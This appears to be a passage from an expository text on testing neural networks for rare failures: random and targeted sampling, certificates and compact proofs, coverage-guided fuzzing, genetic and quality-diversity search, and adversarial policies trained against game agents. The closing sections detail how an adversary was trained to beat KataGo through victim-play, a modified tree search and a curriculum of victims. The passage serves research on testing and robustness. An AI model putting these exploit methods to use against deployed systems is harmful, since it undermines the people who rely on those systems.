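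Testing a million questions would therefore almost certainly find a counterexample, but the faulty adder would usually still count as 99.999% accurate in the same run under Quirke and colleagues' rule.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a test with a much smaller sample. An AI research agent entered AdderBoard, a contest for the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Its five-parameter entry was right on all 10,010 test additions with each of three random seeds. That is convincing evidence of 99% accuracy, which is all the contest requires. But there are 10²⁰ possible inputs, and a sample of 10,010 would miss a fault as rare as the faulty adder's about 96% of the time.

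Testers who suspect a particular kind of failure can include more of the inputs likely to cause it. An early network of Quirke and colleagues made errors on long carries, which are rare in random training questions. The team therefore changed the training data by picking one of the two numbers and altering a random subset of its digits so that those columns added up to 9. The same method works for testing. If each column has a 50% chance of being altered, the faulty adder fails on about 1.1% of questions, 2,500 times as often as before, and about 260 questions give a 95% chance of finding the fault. The sample still includes many ordinary questions, so it can also catch a fault that the tester did not expect.

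In games, the source of the sample matters even more. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tested game programs that, like Leela, combine a network with tree search and learn by playing themselves. One game was Chomp, in which players take turns removing a square from a grid along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left corner loses. An exact solver judged the moves. The best programs, which had also learned from the solver's moves during training, got all 793 judged moves right in 60 complete games against themselves on a 10 × 11 board. But when started from positions produced by random legal moves, they were wrong in 6 of 35.

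Programs playing themselves tend to stay on familiar lines, so even a perfect record can leave untested positions that an unusual opponent could bring about. Every position could have been tested here instead of a sample, because the squares left in Chomp always form a staircase, which limits a 10 × 11 board to 352,716 possible positions. At two tests a second, checking them all would take about two days for each program.

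### Networks that pass and still fail

Trained networks can have faults as rare as the one in the invented adder. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) trained transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers is correct. They trained 150 networks each for 8, 10 and 12 bits. Every network first had to pass two checks without an error, each using up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. For each pair, the check included the correct sum and every sum that differed from it in one bit.

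The researchers then tested the networks on every pair they had held back, a quarter of the total, with the same kinds of proposed sums. One 8-bit network made 2 errors. Ten of the 10-bit networks made errors, with a median of 5 each, as did 44 of the 12-bit networks, with a median of 15.5. The held-back set for 10 bits has about 3.1 million questions, so a median of 5 is a failure rate below two in a million.

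The ten faulty 10-bit networks had no errors in common, so exposing them all takes ten well-chosen questions, one for each network. A tester sampling at random would need 3,010,601 questions, about 96% of the whole set, for a 95% chance of catching all ten. The sample has to be this large probably because at least one of the networks made only a single error.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also tried a smaller set, keeping only the correct sum and the three sums that differ from it in one of the three highest bits. This cut the 10-bit set to a third of its size but kept 90.3% of the networks' errors. At 12 bits it kept 80%, but one faulty network made no errors on the smaller set, so it would have passed any number of tests drawn from it.

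Their theoretical result shows why a well-chosen list of questions cannot fix this in general. They define a certificate as a set of questions and correct answers that rules out every function a given type of circuit or network can compute, except the correct one. Some functions have short certificates. But for circuits built from threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough, allowing one extra gate can make the length of the shortest certificate grow exponentially with the number of input bits.

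The proof divides the inputs into blocks and uses the extra gate to build, for each block, a circuit that is wrong only inside that block. One question can rule out at most one of these circuits, so a certificate needs at least one question per block. The proof for transformers works the same way with one extra attention head, a part of the network that moves information between positions in the input. These circuits and transformers are constructions for the proof, and training might rarely produce anything so hard to test. But 40 of the 44 faulty 12-bit networks had no errors in common with one another, so questions that expose one network may be of little use for testing the next.

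### Proofs in place of runs

All of these tests treat the victim as a black box. A searcher who has the weights can sometimes prove that one calculation covers many inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) on 151 small transformers, each trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are only 64⁴, or 16.8 million, such lists, so the researchers could run each network on all of them. This brute-force check took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations per network and gave its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

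To do better, they used mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's weights produce its answers. They found that the networks attend much more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. This let them check a small set of lists and draw conclusions about the rest. A "pure" list contains only its largest number, its last number and at most one other. For the list 5, 40, 12, 7, the related pure lists keep 40 as the largest number and 7 in last place, and use only numbers from the original. Examples are 5, 40, 5, 7 and 12, 40, 12, 7.

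Gross and colleagues essentially proved that if the network is right on all the related pure lists, it is right on the original. For each combination of numbers, they assumed the order that is worst for the network, so they didn't have to try every order. The calculation took about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. Like sorting inputs into classes, this method generalizes from one input to many, but the generalization follows from the network's structure instead of being assumed.

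These proofs give a looser answer. If a worst case fails, the proof counts the original list as wrong even if the network gets it right. A guarantee of 95.3% allows about 787,000 wrong lists, but the networks got an average of about 13,000 wrong. A proof with 2²¹ operations guaranteed only 70.2%, and some other short proofs guaranteed almost nothing. The main difficulty is that these proofs approximate several parts of the network at once and have to assume that the small errors combine in the worst possible way, which they do not do in practice.

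Such a guarantee limits how common failures can be but doesn't identify any. Failures can occur only on lists for which the proof doesn't establish that the network is correct, so a tester could run the network on those and skip the other 95%.

The method is most useful where brute force is impossible. For finding the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. The proof with pure lists guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. The researchers could only estimate the true accuracy from a sample, which gave about 99.5%.

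Later work has extended these proofs to other small networks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer that adds numbers modulo 59. They found that one of its layers approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one rectangle. They could therefore bound the layer's error from its weights, in time proportional to the number of weights, without running every input. There are only 3,481 possible questions, so testing them all is trivial and the proof is mainly a trial of the method. The bound also covers only the error in one layer's output, so a further step would be needed to bound the number of wrong answers.

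Two papers give reasons for the small scale. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the main bottleneck as having to write each proof by hand, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both proofs and automatic verification are hard to scale to modern transformers. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) worked with a network the size of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, but only after removing one type of layer and replacing some attention heads with short programs. An automatic solver then verified, on 1,280 prompts, the part of the network that closes quotation marks.

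Running all 1,280 prompts takes moments and could have confirmed the answers. The solver also showed that the answers stay the same under any change of up to 0.01 in the network's final internal values. No finite number of runs could cover every such change, because those values vary continuously.

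## Evolutionary search and fuzzing

Unlike random testing, evolutionary search and fuzzing use earlier results to choose new inputs. They keep the inputs that came close to a failure or drew new behaviour from the victim, then look for counterexamples among slightly altered copies. They need only a way to run the victim and a score, not derivatives, so they work on digits, chess positions and program text. Their advantage over random testing depends mostly on the choice of score.

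### The loop

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of randomly altered inputs. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, describe the loop behind AFL and similar fuzzers, which have found thousands of bugs in ordinary software. With the validity check written out as a separate step, it goes like this:

1. Start with a pool of valid inputs, which fuzzers call seeds.
2. Pick a seed and mutate it, for example by flipping a bit, replacing a block or splicing two seeds together.
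3. Check that the mutant is a valid input, and discard it if not.
4. Run the victim on the mutant and let the oracle judge the output. Record any failure.
5. Give the mutant a score.
6. Add the mutant to the pool if its score is good enough, and otherwise discard it. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Evolutionary algorithms follow much the same loop under other names. The pool is a population, the score is fitness and a round of mutation is a generation. They usually also make some offspring by crossover, which combines parts of two parents.

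Step 3 can determine whether the search finds anything interesting. Xie and colleagues point out that random changes to a file often produce invalid input that the program rejects immediately, so general-purpose fuzzers tend to find shallow bugs, such as errors in the code that reads the input. The faulty adder avoids this problem if each mutation replaces one digit with another, because the result is always a valid question.

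### What a good score is worth

In 45 of 100 random questions, the units digits already produce a carry. Starting from one of these questions, a mutation replaces one of the twelve digits with one of the nine other digits, so there are 108 equally likely mutations. The score is the number of consecutive places, starting with the tens, that the carry passes through.

To raise the score by one, the search must make the next column add up to exactly 9. Exactly two mutations do this, whatever the column's two digits are. If the column holds 3 + 4, for example, the 3 can become a 5 or the 4 can become a 6. On average, one try in 54 succeeds. The search discards any mutant that breaks the chain, so the score never falls, and five steps take about 270 tries. The true average is slightly lower, because one column in ten already adds up to 9 by chance.

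When the only feedback is pass or fail, mutation does no better than random testing. A random question with one random digit changed is another random question, so finding a failure takes about 222,000 tries on average.

A rough score helps, but less than the exact one. Suppose the searcher suspects that carries matter and counts how many columns carry, ignoring whether each carry came from the column before. Every question in which all six columns carry then gets the maximum score, but only one in 5,033 of these questions fails. A search that accepts equal scores soon reaches these questions, then moves among them without further guidance from the score. Because neighbouring questions resemble each other, it needs roughly 12,000 tries to find a failing one, about 45 times as many as with the exact score but still far fewer than with no score.

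### Code coverage

Both of those scores came from a person who suspected carries. For ordinary programs, fuzzers can get a useful score without any theory of the fault. Before the search, they add small instructions to the program that record which parts of its code run. Code coverage is the set of parts that have run so far, and a mutant goes into the pool if it adds to that set. Software testers call this greybox fuzzing, since the fuzzer sees a little of the program's inner workings without analysing its logic. (Gray-box access to a Go network is a different arrangement.)

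Coverage is especially helpful with nested conditions. Suppose the faulty adder is an ordinary program whose faulty line sits inside six nested conditions: the units digits must sum to 10 or more, then the tens digits must sum to 9, then the hundreds digits, and so on. The first question to satisfy the tens condition runs a line that no earlier question has run, so the fuzzer saves it. The same happens at each further condition. The fuzzer therefore progresses one condition at a time, like the search that scored the length of the chain, but without any built-in information about carries.

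The fuzzer climbs more slowly because the pool also contains the seeds from lower steps. If it picks seeds uniformly, it mutates the most advanced one every time in the first stage, half the time in the second and a fifth of the time in the fifth. The expected total is 54 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 810 tries. Always picking the newest seed would reduce this to 270, but that seed may be a dead end. As a compromise, Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, made the chance of picking a seed fall exponentially with its age, and found this faster than uniform choice in their fuzzer.

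Whether coverage shows partial progress depends on how the programmer wrote the code. If a single condition checked all five columns at once, no mutant would run a new line until all five were right, and coverage would help no more than a pass-or-fail result. The same happens if the program handles every column with the same few lines in a loop, because a handful of questions then runs all the ordinary code. A fuzzer that also counted how often each line runs could still detect some progress.

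### Coverage inside a neural network

Odena and Goodfellow explain that a neural network is mostly a sequence of matrix multiplications, and that the branches in its code depend far more on the sizes of the matrices than on their values. Two inputs that lead to very different answers will therefore often run exactly the same lines of code.

TensorFuzz therefore uses activations, the numbers that the neurons output for a given input. It adds a mutant to the pool if the distance from the mutant's activations to the closest list of activations already stored is greater than a set limit L. Counting every new list as new coverage would be useless, because almost any change to the input produces one. Tracking the last layer or the one before it was often enough. Choosing the layers and L takes trial and error.

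Odena and Goodfellow compared TensorFuzz with random search on three small targets. The first was a classifier of handwritten digits whose loss included a deliberately bad formula that could return "not a number". The classifier was 98% accurate on validation images, and no image in the dataset triggered the error. TensorFuzz triggered it in all ten runs, while random search never did in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. A gradient attack would have had trouble finding this error, because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary output is to "not a number".

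The second test compared a digit classifier with a copy whose numbers had been cut from 32 bits to 16, a way of saving memory called quantization. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz then altered images by at most 0.4 per pixel and found disagreements starting from 70% of the images it tried, whereas random search found none with the same number of mutations. The limit is large, but Odena and Goodfellow argue that nearly all images within it still clearly show one digit. When the classifiers disagree on such an image, at least one of them is wrong.

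The third target was a small language model that wrote Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. TensorFuzz inserted, deleted or replaced characters in the opening text, so this test's inputs are the closest to those that defeat gradient methods. In 24 hours TensorFuzz got the model to produce six of ten forbidden words, and random search got one. Both methods also made the model repeat words. With one run of each method, luck could account for part of the gap.

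Xie and colleagues' DeepHunter does more to keep mutants valid. It alters photographs and images of digits by changing contrast, brightness, blur or noise, or by shifting, scaling, shearing or rotating the image. It makes at most one geometric change to an image, because several in a row could make it unrecognizable. For the other changes, it lets a few pixels change by any amount or many pixels change by a limited amount. It assumes that the correct label stays the same within these limits, which makes each alteration a metamorphic relation.

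DeepHunter can take its feedback from any of six coverage measures that count neurons. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the basic measure, neuron coverage, which is the percentage of neurons whose output rose above a threshold on at least one test input. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes it as the counterpart of statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests have run. Finer measures divide each neuron's range of values during training into sections and count how many the tests have reached, or check whether any test has pushed a neuron outside that range.

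Xie and colleagues tested DeepHunter on three image datasets and seven networks. They report that it raised coverage considerably, found misclassified images and found images that only the quantized version of a network got wrong. The rise in coverage is unsurprising because the search selects for it. The errors would support the use of coverage only if the same alterations found fewer errors when the search did not select for coverage.

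### The dispute over neuron coverage

A test cannot expose a fault in a program if it never runs the faulty line, so running more lines removes one reason for missing the fault. In a neural network, activating more neurons is less closely tied to finding failures, because a failure can come from an unusual combination of neurons that have each been active many times before.

Suppose a network version of the faulty adder has one neuron that fires when the units digits add up to 10 or more, and one for each other column that fires when its digits add up to 9. Fifty random questions have about a 97% chance of activating each of the six neurons at least once, which is 100% neuron coverage, but only about a 0.02% chance of including a failure. TensorFuzz's test would do better on this network. A question that activates a new combination of neurons lies at some distance from all the stored ones,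 and there are only 64 combinations, so the pool can build up to the failing one, in which all six fire. This would be harder in larger networks, which have far more combinations.

Real networks can also reach high neuron coverage quickly. Odena and Goodfellow cite a finding that 25 random images of digits brought one classifier close to 100%. Pei and colleagues measured only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on three other classifiers after running all 10,000 test images. The networks and probably the thresholds differed, which is a reason not to read much into a coverage percentage.

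From 2019 on, several studies checked whether coverage correlates with failures. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that misclassified images lie almost everywhere in the space that the finer coverage measures divide up. If so, a search aimed at errors would find them wherever it looked, because of its aim and not its coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported the finding stated in its title.

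Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether raising neuron coverage improves tests. They added a reward for higher neuron coverage to PGD, the gradient attack on images. The extra coverage made the tests expose fewer defects, look less natural and push the network's answers towards a narrower set of labels.

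Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared DeepHunter with plain PGD in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that they found DeepHunter less effective, and that retraining on its test cases raised coverage without a matching rise in quality. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) calculated the rank correlation between coverage and the number of faults exposed across many subsets of test inputs. One of the coverage measures, close to the idea behind TensorFuzz, scores an input by how far its activations lie from those of the training data. This measure did not correlate significantly with faults for any dataset or network, and the study concluded that coverage is generally a poor indicator of faults.

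The best argument for coverage-driven methods is that they may find failures that gradient attacks miss. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* repeated the comparison and confirmed that coverage-driven methods are less effective than gradient-based ones. But when the researchers retrained the networks on images from gradient attacks, the networks still failed on the images that the coverage-driven methods had found. The coverage-driven methods had therefore reached failures that the gradient attacks did not represent, which is a good reason to run both. This doesn't show that coverage was responsible, because the coverage-driven methods also altered the images in different ways.

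The comparison with PGD matters less for discrete inputs, where PGD cannot run. The practical choice there is whether to use mutation with or without coverage, and mutation with coverage did better in TensorFuzz's three small comparisons. None of this evidence justifies treating high coverage as a sign that few failures remain. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews a newer proposed measure, which looks at whole layers and the distribution of their values.

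### Genetic search on Leela Chess Zero

If the victim's output is a number, the search may not need coverage, because the size of a violation can serve as the score. Fluri and colleagues did this with Leela Chess Zero, which rates a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). The difference between its ratings of a pawnless position and of the same position rotated measures how badly the symmetry relation fails.

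Their random test of 200,000 pawnless boards had already found violations. With 400 positions evaluated per search, the rating changed by more than 0.25 on 0.6% of the boards and by more than 0.5 on 0.09%, or about 180 boards. Another test swapped the two sides' places in 400,000 positions from master games, and the rating changed by more than 0.5 in fewer than 0.01% of them. The two tests check different relations, but the familiar positions probably contributed to the lower rate, since Leela learned from ordinary games.

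For the genetic search, Fluri and colleagues ran Leela at a stronger setting of 1,600 evaluated positions. The search starts with 1,000 random boards on which both sides have the same four pieces. A board's fitness is the difference between Leela's ratings of the board and of the same board rotated 180 degrees. The algorithm selects boards with high fitness and pairs them at random. Crossover swaps matching pieces between the two boards, such as both knights on one for both bishops on the other, which preserves the balance of pieces.

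Each board then gets one random mutation. This may move a piece to any empty square or to a neighbouring one, play a legal move without a capture, change whose turn it is, rotate or flip the board, or replace one type of piece for both players. The search restarts with new random boards after at most 20 generations, until it has analysed 50,000 boards in total. The random search analysed the same number. The table gives the share of boards whose rating changed by more than each amount.

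| Change in rating | Random search | Genetic, first run | Genetic, second run | Genetic, third run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 8.5% |
| More than 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| More than 1.0 | 0% | 0% | under 0.01% | 0% |

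Fluri and colleagues summarize this as up to nine times more failures, which is the ratio in the first run for changes above 0.75. Random search found only about five such boards, so the exact ratio means little. The comparison for changes above 0.5 is more reliable, with about 25 boards for random search and 100 to 250 for the genetic search. The genetic search's second run also found a change greater than 1, which is more than the gap between a draw and a certain win, while random search found nothing that large.

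The genetic search found fewer small changes than random search did. This may be because it compared each board only with its 180-degree rotation, whereas the main random experiment took the largest difference over seven symmetries. If the random search in the table also took the largest of seven, the comparison understates what the genetic search gained.

The gain of four to ten times at the 0.5 level is modest next to the faulty adder, where a good score cut the search by a factor of more than 800. The adder's score rises by one for each column set correctly, whereas a small change to a chess position can remove an inconsistency altogether, so a board with a large difference may have many neighbours with none. The chess search was also short, at twenty generations.

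### Agents that act over many steps

A game-playing agent makes a long series of decisions, so a test case has to put it in a particular situation and let it play on. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) did this with agents that had learned Super Mario Bros. by trial and error.

The method first finds one route through a level by depth-first search, trying button presses one after another and backing up whenever Mario dies. The points on the successful route where the search had to back up are boundary states, where one choice leads to certain death and another leads towards the goal. The testers replay the route up to a boundary state, hand control to the agent for 40 steps and count a failure if Mario dies. They ran each test ten times because the outcome can vary.

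The agent with the largest set of moves failed about 38% of these tests, while an agent that could only run fast and jump to the right failed 10%. All the agents could make the moves on the original route, so each had a way to survive. Testing a few steps before and after each boundary state exposed more failures. The boundary states came from the depth-first search, not from evolution, and finding them requires a solution to the level. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* that this requirement limits where the method can be used, and games with random events make it harder to meet. If the rarest outcome of an action has a 10% chance, the search must repeat every action 22 times to have a 90% chance of seeing that outcome.

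The evolutionary part of the method produces a variety of situations. A genetic algorithm starts with the button presses of the successful route and inserts, removes, changes or appends presses, over 50 generations of 50 sequences. The fitness of a sequence is a weighted sum of three terms:

F = 2 × new states + 1.5 × reward gained + 1 × (1 − reward lost)

The algorithm scales each term to lie between 0 and 1. "New states" counts the game states that no earlier generation had visited, so it measures coverage of the game rather than of the agent's network. Its heavy weight favours exploration. The search does not use the agent under test. Afterwards, the testers play the first part of a sequence, let the agent take over and compare the agent's final reward with that of the full sequence.

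From states early in the level, only the agent with two moves and the longest training did better than the sequences. The fuzzing took a few hours on a laptop, while training the agents took several days on a cluster. Overall, agents that earned more reward had fewer deaths (a correlation of −0.7), but among agents with little training, the safest one earned the least.

Editing button presses also keeps the test cases valid, because the game computes the result of each sequence, so every situation it produces can really occur. Mazouni and colleagues describe a genetic search that instead joins the first part of one recorded episode to the last part of another. It joins episodes only where their states are similar, but keeping the results realistic was still difficult. Test tools for self-driving cars rely on handwritten rules to keep scenarios realistic, for example that the weather must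 not change too fast.

### An archive of different failures

A search that rewards only the size of a failure tends to return many copies of the same one. In the Leela experiment, each generation of boards comes from the best boards of the previous one, so several of the 100 to 250 large violations could be variants of a single position. The table counts boards, and counting distinct faults instead might show a smaller advantage or none.

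Quality-diversity algorithms are evolutionary algorithms that search for many different high-scoring inputs instead of a single best one. The simplest, MAP-Elites, divides the possible inputs into cells according to a few features that the searcher chooses, and stores at most one input per cell. The algorithm picks a stored input, mutates it, scores the mutant and works out which cell it belongs to. The mutant takes the cell if the cell is empty or if the current occupant has a lower score. A strong failure in one cell therefore cannot displace a weaker one in another cell, and a mutant of one failure can become the starting point for finding a different one.

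*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) used this in a method called MADRID to test TiZero, which plays simulated football with a team of cooperating agents. TiZero had trained for 45 days and outperformed earlier systems by a wide margin. Each input gives the starting coordinates of 20 players and the ball, and a mutation adds a small random amount to each coordinate. MADRID divides the field into 160 cells and groups inputs by the cell where the ball starts.

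The oracle is harder to supply, because conceding a goal from a hopeless position is no mistake. MADRID checks whether some other team would have done better from the same position. It has 51 reference teams: 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple bots that come with the game. For a starting arrangement θ, a reference team R and TiZero T, the score is the estimated regret,

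regret = V(R, T) − V(T, T)

where V(A, B) is the average result for team A against team B from that arrangement, with 1 if A scores, −1 if B scores and 0 if neither does within 128 steps. If an early version of TiZero scores against the final version where the final version cannot, better play was possible. None of the reference teams plays perfectly, so the true regret may be larger but, apart from sampling error, cannot be smaller. Mazouni and colleagues describe a similar definition from AI planning, by which a policy has a bug if another policy does better.

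The archive has a separate set of 160 cells for each reference team, or 8,160 in all. A high-scoring cell therefore identifies a region of the field and a reference team that plays better than TiZero there. Samvelyan and colleagues found arrangements in which TiZero failed to attack effectively near the opponent's goal, misjudged the offside rule or scored own goals. Any spectator would notice the own goals, but TiZero's strong overall results had given little sign of this weakness.

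These arrangements, like the altered Go boards of Lan and colleagues, may never come up in a match that TiZero plays from the kickoff, so they give little evidence of how often it would lose such a match.

An arrangement can also fill a cell in the archive by chance, because the football simulator is random and MADRID averages four repetitions for each arrangement. Suppose the reference team and TiZero are equally good from some position, each scoring in half its games and never conceding. On average, once in 256 trials the reference team will score in all four of its games and TiZero in none of its four, giving an apparent regret of 1. An archive that keeps the highest score found will collect such accidents from thousands of mutants. Playing each saved arrangement many more times, without selecting on the new results, would separate real weaknesses from lucky runs.

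## Training an adversary with reinforcement learning

MADRID chose where the football players stood, so the weaknesses it found might never matter in a match that starts from the kickoff. An opponent that plays whole games using only legal moves avoids this problem, because any mistake it draws from the victim can happen in real play. An adversarial policy is an agent that has learned to beat one fixed victim in this way, with the result of the game as the oracle.

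Training computes gradients only for the adversary's own network. The victim just has to supply moves, so it can contain tree search, step functions or anything else without a useful derivative.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, explain why a fixed victim simplifies the problem. In a two-player game, the next state depends on the actions of both players. If the victim always chooses its action by the same rule, the searcher can treat that rule as part of the environment, which leaves a game with one player:

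T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from π(s)

Here s is the state of the game, a is the adversary's action, b is the victim's action, π is the victim's fixed rule for choosing b, and T gives the next state. Training the adversary doesn't require knowledge of π. The adversary plays many games and gets a reward for each win, and the learning algorithm adjusts its network to make the actions that led to wins more likely.

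### Exploitability

Exploitability is how much better than the game's fair value the best possible opponent does against a fixed player. If u(a, v) is the average result of opponent a against victim v, and w is the fair value, then for any trained adversary a′

u(a′, v) − w ≤ max over all a of u(a, v) − w = exploitability of v

For example, suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always picks paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, a gain of 0.25 per game. No other strategy does better and the game's fair value is 0, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. A half-trained adversary that alternates between paper and rock gains only 0.125. That proves the player is exploitable but understates by how much, because any trained adversary's gain is only a lower bound on exploitability.

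In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) measured how far such bounds fall short, using a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes for which researchers had already computed exact answers. Against a player who acts at random, the best possible opponent wins 8.8 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per hand, added over the two seats. Their trained adversary won 7.96, or 90% of the maximum. An older method, local best response, which combines a short search with a handwritten estimate of each position, won 5.69, or 65%. Against a player who always calls, the older method did slightly better than the trained adversary, because its handwritten estimate matched that behaviour exactly.

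The result also depends heavily on the details of the search. Timbers and colleagues cite a test of local best response in no-limit poker in which the estimate for one fixed player ranged from 496 to 3,763, depending on which bet sizes the search considered. These victims were also easy to exploit, since a random player makes mistakes everywhere and gives an adversary plenty to learn from. Against a strong program that rarely makes mistakes, a trained adversary could fall much further short of the best possible opponent.

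### Winning without standing up

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had learned to compete by self-play, training against earlier versions of their opponents. In one game, a humanoid blocker has to stop a humanoid runner from reaching a finish line. A blocker trained by self-play won 47% of games against the runner. The adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

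Training the adversary took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of what the victims had received, and about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary had access only to the victim's actions, which is less than the gray-box attackers of KataGo had. It received a reward only at the end of each game.

To test whether any strange opponent would confuse the runner, Gleave and colleagues tried a blocker that moved at random and one that didn't move at all. Both won less than 1% of games, so the adversary's particular positions mattered.

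They then replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. This made the runner worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of games instead of 47%. But against the adversary, this runner won 99% of games. This is strong evidence that the adversary had been winning through what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it.

The method worked less well in other games. In a sumo match the adversary loses if it falls, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two, fewer than opponents from the original training did. The method also did poorly in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling less of the victim's input, 15 numbers for the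 four-legged robots compared with 24 for the humanoids. That explanation fits the results, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two body types, which differ in many other ways.

### How the attack on KataGo works

Go is a harder test, because KataGo searches ahead and has far more training. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a fixed KataGo, adapting the method that produced KataGo. In that method, a network plays against itself, using tree search to choose moves, and learns to predict the moves that the search preferred and the winner of each game. Wang and colleagues made four changes to this method.

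The first change was to replace one of the two players with a frozen copy of KataGo, a method called victim-play. The adversary learns only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo.

The second change was to the tree search. On the adversary's turns, the search explores the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average estimate of the adversary's chances over the positions explored after move c. P(c) is the probability that the adversary's network assigns to c, N is the number of positions explored from the current one, n(c) is the number explored after c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that look good, and the second favours moves that the search has rarely tried.

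On the opponent's turns, the sampling version of the adversarial search runs KataGo's network on the position and draws the reply from the probabilities the network returns. An ordinary search would instead look for the reply that its own network rates worst for the adversary, which would be a poor model of KataGo.

Suppose the adversary can choose between an ordinary move that wins 10% of the time and a trap that wins if KataGo ignores it and loses otherwise. An ordinary search finds the correct reply to the trap and scores the trap near zero. If KataGo's network gives 80% of its probability to moves that ignore the trap, the adversarial search scores it near 80%.

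The sampling version is accurate for a victim that plays without search but underestimates one that searches. The recursive version instead runs KataGo's full tree search at each of KataGo's turns, which multiplies the number of evaluations by the victim's number of visits. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, each adversary move would take about 2.5 million evaluations. The extra computation can be worthwhile. An adversary trained only against KataGo without search won 15% of games against KataGo with 8 visits when it used the sampling version, and 88% when it used the recursive one.

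Third, the adversary began with random weights. Gray-box access rules out copying KataGo's weights, and starting fresh also encourages the adversary to explore unusual strategies instead of becoming a better version of KataGo. Its network is small and needs about one forty-eighth as much arithmetic per position as KataGo's. A random network loses practically every game to a strong one, so training on wins and losses alone would give it the kind of flat score that makes evolutionary search fail. KataGo's training method also trains the network to predict other things, such as who will own each point on the board. These vary between lost games, so the adversary can learn from them before its first win.

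Finally, Wang and colleagues trained the adversary against a curriculum of increasingly strong victims. KataGo's developers publish networks from its whole training history, so the adversary could start against an old one and move to the next when it won more than half its games. After the newest network, Wang and colleagues raised KataGo's visits instead, and the adversary had to win 75% of its games to move on.

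The faulty adder shows why this helps. Suppose it had earlier versions, the first failing whenever a carry passed through one column, the next only when it passed through two, and so on up to five. The first version fails on 4.5% of random questions. An adversary that has learned to defeat one version will defeat the next about one time in ten, even if it fills in the extra column at random. It therefore gets frequent rewards at every stage, whereas against the final version alone it would wait about 222,000 questions for its first reward.

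An attack that beats a newer Go network may not beat an older one. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on the newest network also worked on one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not on a very early one. An adversary that beat the very early network did badly against the later ones. The curriculum still worked, probably because the adversary kept training at each stage.

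### The pass attack

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's newest network playing without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 days of computing on one V100, a graphics processor used for machine learning. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's own training took at least 15,881 such days, so the attack used about 0.13% as much computing.

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. The match used Tromp–Taylor rules, under which a computer scores the final board without discussion between the players. An empty area belongs to a player only if it borders that player's stones and no others. The adversary secured one corner and left scattered stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, and then the adversary passed. The adversary scored its corner, but KataGo got no credit for the area containing the adversary's stones.

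Human players would have agreed that those scattered stones were dead and removed them, and KataGo would have won easily. Some people therefore argued that KataGo passed because its developers had built it to play in a human-friendly way, but Wang and colleagues had switched off its options for this. KataGo's network also receives the scoring rules as input, and it had trained on the rules used in these games at least as often as on any other set.

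The reply convincingly shows that KataGo lost under the rules it was playing by. But the games are much weaker evidence that KataGo misjudges who controls the board, which is what most Go players would want to know.

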